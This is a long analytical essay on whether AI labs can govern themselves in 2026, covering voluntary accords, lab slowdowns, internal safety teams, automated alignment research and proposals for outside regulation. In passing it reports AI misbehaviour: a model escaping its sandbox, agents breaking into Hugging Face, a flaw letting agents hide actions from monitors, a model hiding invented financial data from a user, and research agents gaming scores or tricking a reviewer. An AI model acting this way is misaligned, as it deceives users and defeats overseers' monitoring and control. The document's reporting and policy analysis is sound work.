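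The accord also covers only the companies that signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting without signing. New companies may matter more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a lab pursuing AI that improves itself, has raised $650 million. The lab has made no promise under the accord, and a court might take years to decide that the accord had become an industry custom.

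The people in the room disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it "a start".

### What the labs moved in 2026

The labs' conduct in 2026 is better evidence for self-government than anything they signed. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to make the changes in this table, and most of the changes took time, chips or staff that the companies could have used for new products.

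| Lab | Change | Reported size | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, August | Two weeks | Time lost on one kind of training |
| OpenAI | Expanded monitoring, August | About 20% | Extra compute on top of the work it monitors, not a share of all its compute |
| Anthropic | Moved technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, late 2026 | Dozens, then more than 100 others | A head count, not a share of staff |
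| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model, November | At least six weeks | Delay to one model |
| Anthropic | Began an experiment with a waiting period for each new model that advances the frontier, November | 14 days | Time in which the model may not help to develop more capable AI |

In its August announcement, OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing and that it had slowed down to meet its own standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run was on hold at the time. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, OpenAI went further and paused training and testing of its most capable models.

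Anthropic's changes are large by the standards of the field. Mathur reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it ended, and that Anthropic was moving four times as many at once, including some of its senior technical leaders. The 14-day wait is a clever way to favour safety work. Once Anthropic has cleared a new model for internal use, its alignment and security researchers can use it immediately, while colleagues who want to use it to help build its successor have to wait.

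All these figures come from the companies, and they are hard to compare. OpenAI's 20 per cent is an overhead, so if the company adds 20 units of compute for monitoring to every 100 units for other work, monitoring takes a sixth of the combined amount. Its share of the company's total compute is smaller if some work goes unmonitored. Anthropic's hundred people are spread over four kinds of work, including security, which protects the company's own property. None of the figures shows how much compute went to research on controlling superintelligence.

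The same executives can reverse every one of these changes. OpenAI had already shifted its priorities quickly in response to a competitor. The Irish Times reported that Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. Ten current and former employees told the newspaper that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind its chatbot. OpenAI's chief research officer disputed that description, but the company's leaders were free to make such a change.

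It's also hard to say how voluntary the 2026 changes were. Both companies acted in a year of embarrassing break-ins, while states passed AI laws, Congress considered a bill on frontier models, and prosecutors and regulators opened investigations, as Crowell & Moring describes. A company's announcement that it is slowing down will look much the same whether its leaders are being careful or hoping to head off something worse. The labs might have done less without the threat of regulation.

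### The cost of being careful alone

A lab that moves chips and researchers from making models more capable to safety work may fall behind a rival that doesn't. If customers and investors then leave, the lab loses its influence and its less careful rival sets the pace. Even an executive who sincerely worries about superintelligence could therefore decide to spend little on safety. Many of the labs' critics and defenders agree that this is the hardest problem for self-government.

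A simple model gives a rough estimate of how quickly safety work would shrink a lab's lead. Suppose two labs have equal resources and progress depends only on how much each puts into capabilities. If the leading lab diverts a share *s* of its resources to safety and its rival diverts nothing, the leader loses *s* months of its lead every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*s* months. A lab with a three-month lead would stay ahead for 30 months if it diverted 10 per cent, and for 15 months if it diverted 20 per cent. Halting for six weeks would use up half of that lead.

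The model probably overestimates how far a lab falls behind when it moves chips and researchers to safety work, because the last few of each add less than the first few, and some safety work improves products. But it may underestimate the effect if a lab uses its best AI system to build the next one, because an early lag could then compound.

Amodei's figures are consistent with this. He called a six-week delay substantial because American labs are so close together and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. He evidently thought Anthropic could give up that much, though a lab in third place would have no lead to give up. He said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

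Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay, when it had been a public company for 11 days, ABC News reports. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise is some evidence against the view that markets always force a lab to hurry.

The length of Anthropic's waiting period suggests that the company has limited freedom to act alone. According to Mathur, Amodei would like the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every lab, but Anthropic is trying 14 days. There may be practical reasons for starting small, and Amodei said the company could lengthen the wait. But the obvious explanation is that a long wait puts a company at a much greater disadvantage when its competitors don't wait too.

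Many people in the industry now want to coordinate, because no lab would lose ground to the others if every lab diverted the same share. So far the labs have mostly slowed down one at a time. Constantin reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor its model. Labs would compare models using several tests, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

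An agreement of this kind could be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and a joint promise to train models more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. Crowell & Moring warns that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but it would have to draft the exemption narrowly, or companies could use it to keep prices high and newcomers out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* itself says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If companies need an exemption before they can agree to restrain themselves, their self-governance depends on the state.

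The leaders of the two labs that moved most in 2026 don't say that self-government is enough. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," Amodei wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, and he has asked for legislation that would bind every frontier developer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in a September essay for "mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until those existed. Altman called the essay "an important post", The Indian Express reports. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford, so their support doesn't prove that the rules are good. But Amodei is asking for limits on the most capable models, which would restrict his own company first. Under such rules, labs could still write most of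 their own procedures, but they couldn't drop them whenever a competitor pulled ahead.

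## The case that internal safety teams are indispensable

A lab's own staff can examine a model while it is still in training, and they can change it. By the time anyone else gets a look, the lab has usually made most of the decisions that determine how the model behaves. The case for internal safety teams starts from this fact and has four premises:

1. Some of the work needed to control superintelligence requires daily access to unreleased models, their training data and the training runs themselves.
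2. Only the lab's employees have that access early enough to use it.
3. Lab leaders are most likely to cut this work when competition is fiercest.
4. The work is also most needed then, because labs train and release models faster.

If all four claims hold, a lab needs a safety team, and somebody has to protect the team's resources from the lab's own leaders. Only the claims about competition support the need for protection, since someone could agree that only insiders can do the work and still trust executives to pay for it.

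### What insiders do at each stage

The earliest chance to fix a model is during training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. When a few employees tried it, it sometimes took actions they hadn't authorised. Researchers found that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. After they trained the model to remember better, it behaved well for longer. An outside tester could have spotted the unauthorised actions, but fixing the problem required changing how OpenAI trained the model.

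Safety staff also look for flaws in the training itself. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and rewarding a cheat teaches the model to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to clean up the training tasks, and graders to penalise models that exploit them. It also wants to hide a model's written reasoning from graders, because the model could otherwise learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating.

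Employees usually get a model before the public does, so someone has to test it before internal use begins. Gomez and colleagues found in 2025 that outside checks largely did not cover this period. OpenAI's own tests of its long-running model missed several kinds of failure, and the company paused access when employees ran into them. It turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When it replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, OpenAI reports, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. This supports the case for internal teams, although their first tests had failed and the trial of the new safeguards was small and judged by the company itself.

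A lab may have very little time to respond when a model misbehaves during training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers at OpenAI check the model's internal activity at every token (a small chunk of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. A dangerous run could continue for about an hour under this process, and an outside investigator who arrived the next morning would be too late to intervene.

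Insiders also have to write the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Anthropic has said that a full safety case for an AI system could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally give an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. A regulator might eventually read the document, but much of the evidence has to come from the training run. No one can later reconstruct records that the lab didn't keep at the time, which is why OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of its agents' actions in a form that no one can alter.

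OpenAI's guidelines, which Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also cover how to make decisions about a training run. Staff should write down their objections before a run starts, including ways it might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve it. Mowshowitz thinks following all this would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

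The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover use by employees or the public. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. But labs will need some form of safety case if they accept the argument in Pachocki's September essay that further scaling should depend on whether developers can show that their systems remain safe and under human control (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

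### Whether someone else could do the work

Employees have this access because companies grant it, and companies can also grant it to outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let in four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo planned to send six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether models tried to do so during internal use. A safety case would have to answer both questions.

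Outsiders have already found problems that OpenAI's staff had apparently missed. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, reviewed the company's internal system earlier in 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified this.

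So outsiders can also test models and examine the evidence for a safety case. But an outsider who redesigned a model's training would be helping to build the product and could no longer judge it independently. Responding to an alert within half an hour also requires people on call who know the system. An outside body could station such people at the lab permanently, which might be an excellent arrangement, but they would then be an internal safety team with a different employer. The work would still be indispensable, but the company wouldn't have to pay for it.

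Employees' early access also helps the public only if the company passes on what they learn. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in training or testing, the earliest from the previous October. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes one case in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about the hijacked German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

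A public laboratory would have more trouble than embedded outsiders. Semafor's *View*, an August 2026 column on the US government's plans for testing AI, says that the private sector has much more of the knowledge about AI safety. The government was asking labs to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. A month is long enough to test a finished model, but most of the training is over by then. To study training directly, a public laboratory would need access to the companies' training runs or would have to train frontier models itself, and if it trained its own, it would need its own safety team.

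It could still do useful research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Many alignment problems appear in these models too, and methods that work on them sometimes work on larger ones.

### Whether competition squeezes safety work

Some evidence for the claims about competition comes from inside OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that demands on safety were rising because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had become much shorter. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps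 strengthening its safety practices.

But OpenAI's behaviour later that year doesn't fit the theory well. In August, Altman said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted his remarks. A month later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, which in Mowshowitz's view left Anthropic with a clear lead. If leaders always cut safety work when a competitor pulls ahead, we would expect OpenAI to have released the model.

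OpenAI made both decisions after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that a lab will pay for safety once a danger is obvious and has embarrassed it. Researchers studying a danger that has not yet appeared can't cite such an incident, and their work is the easiest to postpone when a rival releases a better model. The claim that leaders cut safety work under pressure is therefore too broad, but it is plausible for long-term research on superintelligence. That research can't safely wait for an accident if people might not recover from the first one.

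### A separate team or safety staff everywhere

A lab can keep its safety researchers in a separate team or spread them among the people building models. OpenAI has been moving toward the second arrangement. In 2025 it split the work of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, among several groups. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the team had by then lost two heads in less than a year. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that the company hired a new head of preparedness in 2026. That July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new job covered both research and safety. Mark Chen said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products.

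OpenAI had made a similar argument for dispersing the Superalignment team. The argument has some merit, because an embedded researcher who notices a faulty grader on the first day can get it fixed, while a separate team might find the problem months later.

Spreading safety staff across a lab creates two problems. One executive then weighs the research schedule against the safety objections to it, and can settle a disagreement before anyone more senior hears about it. The safety budget also becomes harder to protect, because it is difficult to say which salaries and chips belong to it. If an engineer spends half the week improving a model's honesty and half improving its coding, a lab could count that person's whole salary as safety spending.

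The new arrangement has had one visible test. About 11 weeks after the reorganisation, Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, explained that OpenAI would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. So staff in the merged organisation could raise concerns that led the company to drop a model. But this was an easy test, since Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and customers wouldn't have liked the model either. Nobody has yet seen how the merged organisation handles a model that customers would love but the safety staff consider dangerous.

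It is probably best for the people who make a model safer to work with those who train it, and for the people who decide whether it is safe enough to report to someone outside the training team.

### If AI does the research

AI systems can already do some alignment research, which may change what a safety team needs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten common problems, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three were working at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the study used Anthropic's models.

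For each problem, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started with a literature survey that other agents had prepared. Each then repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result and shared it with the other agents.

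On each benchmark (a standard test), the score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one of them sharply lowered the overall score. Closed fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

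For all ten problems, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations, the trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers on seven of the problems. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

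Chen and colleagues say the comparison was lopsided. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. They supplied 30 ideas, or about four per problem, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. With that many attempts, the top score is partly luck. Researchers at frontier labs might also have done better, since they have more time and resources. The study shows that agents can try far more ideas than people can, but not that their ideas are better.

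Another experiment came closer to the work of a lab's own safety team. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on a simulated alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The best method used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

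Only Anthropic could have supplied that early version, so automation doesn't remove the need for inside access. Automation may also greatly increase the need for compute. In the main experiments, 150 half-hour attempts used about 75 chip-hours of training per problem. If each attempt on a frontier model took 1,000 chips for a day (an invented figure), the same search would use 3.6 million chip-hours, or 48,000 times as much. The agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding chips, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

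Headcount is then a poor measure of how much research a team can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that by August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, while the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. Two employees can therefore differ more than tenfold in how much AI labour they direct. A lab could double its safety staff and still fall behind on safety research if it gave most of its agents to capabilities researchers.

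People still have to check the agents' work. The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but a few had tried to trick the reviewer into approving a forbidden method. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. One person spending an hour on each of the 1,601 short papers would need 40 working weeks, so other AI systems did most of the checking.

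Even honest agents could mislead a lab. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with an error that neither they nor the human reviewers notice. The ten problems in the experiment were unusually easy to check because researchers had already built good tests for them. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligent system would turn against its developers. As agents do more of the routine work, a safety team will need fewer people to run experiments and more who can tell when a convincing answer is wrong.

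### The charge of safety-washing

Some critics think that internal safety teams do more harm than good, a problem they call "safety-washing", after the greenwashing of polluting companies. A safety team reassures the public and lawmakers, and helps the lab recruit people who would otherwise refuse to work there. If nobody at the lab were working on the danger, outsiders might insist that the project stop. The team's research can also speed up the project. OpenAI restored employees' access to its long-running model after safety researchers made it behave better, and a model that remembers its instructions is also a better product.

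Some of what the labs say supports the critics. Constantin reports that Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT‑6 Astra three days earlier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy commits Amodei to believing that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that belief is false, a well-run safety team makes a reckless project look responsible.

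Amodei replies that many organisations can now build powerful AI, so how they build it "matters enormously". If one lab's safety researchers resigned in protest, the lab would probably carry on without them, as OpenAI did after the leaders of its Superalignment team left in 2024. This argument is much weaker for the leading lab because, as Amodei concedes, leading speeds up the whole field. It also does little to justify a safety team that never changes what its lab does.

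In 2026, objections from safety staff helped to stop OpenAI's release of GPT‑6.1 Astra. They have also told the public things that a company trying to reassure people would leave out. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, signed a petition with 1,385 others asking the US government to slow AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier-lab employees. Mikita Balesni, one of her colleagues, wrote publicly that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

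OpenAI fired both of them in October 2026, along with a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak. They believe they were fired for their safety advocacy, as thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and committed a further "significant breach of trust", and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. But the dismissals may make other safety staff more reluctant to criticise the company in public, which would make the charge of safety-washing more justified.

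## The case for placing control outside the companies

When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, it didn't have to show the public its evidence. People who want outside control see that as a problem whether or not the three had done anything wrong. A safety team gets its salaries, shares and chips from the company it has to restrain. The public would suffer most of the damage from a dangerous model, but it can't hire, promote or protect the people trying to prevent that damage. On this view, the power to restrain the company should belong to regulators, state-licensed testers and publicly funded researchers.

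The argument holds even if safety staff are honest. Researchers who object too often may quit or lose their jobs, and those who stay will tend to be the ones whose objections the company's leaders can tolerate. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason not to object. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). If blocking a release knocked 10 per cent off the share price, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000, while a civil servant who blocked it would lose nothing.

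Employees who check their own company's work have a conflict of interest, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone but not a reason to do without them. Airlines pay the mechanics who check their planes, and people still fly, partly because the law sets standards for the work and a regulator can ground the airline.

### How little outsiders can do now

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of overseeing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of several requirements from political theory. These require that decisions have a public justification, that an independent body can demand answers and impose consequences, and that someone outside can correct or halt the system. They also require that the people affected can contest decisions, that authority sits at the right level of government, and that the arrangement can survive the failure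 of any one part.

| Arrangement | Requirements rated strained or failing, out of six | Rating for power to correct or halt |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for medical devices that use AI | 1 | Strong |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, as a model for AI inspection | 2 | Strained |
| Sentencing software in American courts | 3 | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | 3 | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 | Failing |
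| Labs' voluntary commitments | 6 | Strained |

The labs' commitments did worst because, in Rost's account, the labs define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Forcing them to publish more wouldn't solve this, since nobody outside has the standing to judge what they publish. Rost's example is the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, when senior researchers left and no outside body had to respond.

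Oddly, the voluntary commitments score better than the UK institute in the last column, because a lab can stop its own model and the institute has no power to stop any. As of early 2026, then, most of the people who could halt a frontier model stood to profit from it.

Rost's description of who judges whom holds up better than his scores, which deserve little weight. He devised the framework and gave every rating alone, and a voluntary scheme will almost automatically fail a test that requires outside enforcement. He acknowledges that he can't tell whether oversight is weaker at the frontier because the models are more capable or because governments haven't built anything better. He also wrote before the White House accord and before outside evaluators began working inside the labs.

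### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports and helped draft its preparedness framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On 3 October 2026, days after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear, which the company calls iterative deployment. Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes him saying that this approach starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) transcribes a radio interview from a week later, in which he said the approach had worked well for chatbots. He said agents that act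 in the world need far more backup protection, and that OpenAI was "not in the right ballpark".

According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have pushed for a fundamental change from within but found this next to impossible because everything was moving so fast. His account matters more than an outside critic's would because he had helped write the rules, but it is still one person's judgement of one company. OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra at about the time he left, and it responded to his essay by saying that it holds back models when it needs to slow down.

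Some readers questioned his motives. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes calls for anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The request is fair, but the answer would reveal little about their motives, because critics who still own shares risk money by speaking, and those who have sold them can speak frankly without that risk.

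People who want outside control can cite Robinson for the claim that insiders can't fix a lab by themselves, but he offers less support for their remedy. His essay asks AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and calls for new science before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. When the radio host asked him for a safety rule, he described an airport where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks exist. He said government could "make that an expectation". He was asking the state to raise the standard of work inside the companies, not to take it over.

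### The powers Amodei wants governments to have

One of the most detailed plans for outside control comes from the head of a lab. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Hot Air, though hostile to him, itemises them:

1. A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with regulators or independent evaluators.
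2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use, after following a set procedure.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
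5. An agency would set safety and security requirements for given levels of capability, and block models that reached a level without meeting them.

Power over training and internal use is the biggest departure from ordinary product regulation. A law that covered only releases would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during testing.

The second and fifth principles both let the state block a model. Under the second, officials have to find that the risk is unacceptable. Under the fifth, they need only find that the model is very capable and that the company hasn't met the requirements. Rost points out that a test can show that a model has some ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If officials had only the second power, an inconclusive test would favour the lab. With the fifth, they can block a very capable model until the lab meets the requirements, even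 if tests of its risk are inconclusive.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a lab takes 180 days to build one model, and each model then helps build its successor in half the time. Without a wait, the fifth model is ready after 349 days. With a 90-day wait before each model can help with the next, the fifth is ready after 709 days, and from then on the lab can finish only about four models a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the fifth model only to day 405.

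The example makes the rule look more effective than it would be, because it assumes that all progress stops during the wait, but the lab's staff and older models could keep working. Even in the example, the lab goes from two new models a year to about four. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". He seems right about the waits, but his claim about the whole plan seems too strong, since an agency willing to use the fifth power could stop a training run.

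Whether any of this would work depends on who decides that a company has done enough. In thezvi, Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doesn't see how to specify them so that a determined company couldn't game them. He says Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy California's AI law, SB 53, and a separate policy that it actually follows. He has the same worry about testing, because the major labs already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a law that merely required this would change little.

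### Who would write the rules, and who would watch the regulator

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks Amodei wants rules that only rich companies can survive. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator. In August 2026, attacking an earlier plan for testing models before release, he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes his argument that the FDA and the aviation regulator take years to approve a product, and that China would win in the meantime.

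The FDA's record with AI is better than that suggests. Rost reports that by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI or machine learning. It also lets manufacturers agree in advance on the changes they may make to a device, so that only other changes need a new review. Rost suggests a similar rule for frontier models, with outside review when a model exceeds limits set in advance. But most of the authorised devices were narrow tools such as scan readers, and none used generative AI, so the FDA's record doesn't show that it could assess a system like Claude in a month.

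A dispute over how to define a frontier model shows what regulatory capture could look like. Hot Air repeats a claim that Anthropic circulated sample legislation defining a frontier model as one that takes 10^25 calculations to train. The largest current models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and the laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. If the claim is accurate, the bill would burden companies far behind the leaders. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies.

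Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, accuses Anthropic of nearly the opposite. He likes Amodei's essay but says in Common Dreams that the only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft from October 2026. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Sacks's fear of heavy rules for Anthropic's rivals and Bullock's fear of light rules for Anthropic could both be right, because a company with enough influence over a bill could get paperwork requirements that small firms can't afford along with limits too weak to stop its own next model.

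Amodei's published terms would reduce that danger somewhat. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that he wants federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter, and that a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused. Bullock proposes a sensible test, which is to write the strong bill that the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

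The testers' independence is also in question. Hot Air claims that the outside auditors are separate from Anthropic only in law, because the same small movement founded, funded and staffed both. The article doesn't establish that Anthropic controls them. But when few people have the necessary skills, many of them will have worked together or taken money from the same donors, so a licensing law would need rules about both.

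Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about making the officials with the kill switch trustworthy, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An official could block one lab to help a politically friendlier rival, or threaten to. A set procedure and appeals to the courts would help against that abuse. They would help less against an official who approves everything, because the lab has no reason to appeal and the public may not learn of the danger until something goes wrong.

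### Whether outsiders could cope

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 to test frontier models before release, has a respectable technical record. It publishes its testing software, Inspect. Rost cites its finding that frontier models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. The models also succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on tests of skills they would need to copy themselves, though the institute thought they were unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions. But the institute sees only what the labs choose to show it, and it can't require changes or stop a release. In early 2026 a bill to make testing compulsory was still a proposal.

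Amodei names the US government's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a body that could hold the power to block models. But the government has asked for 30 days' access before release, which is too late to influence most of the training. The American and British institutes could in principle share the testing, but the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments.

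European officials have more legal power. The EU AI Act allows authorities to withdraw systems that break the rules, although by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities it requires. Those gaps matter less for frontier labs than for a company selling hiring software, for example, because the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself. But the power to take products off the European market is poorly suited to controlling a training run in California.

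METR has no legal power, but its reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that outsiders can be skilled enough. Having enough people is a harder problem. Apollo Research's six people can investigate a few questions at OpenAI, but they can't follow every training run. Anthropic could move more than 100 extra staff to its own safety and security work.

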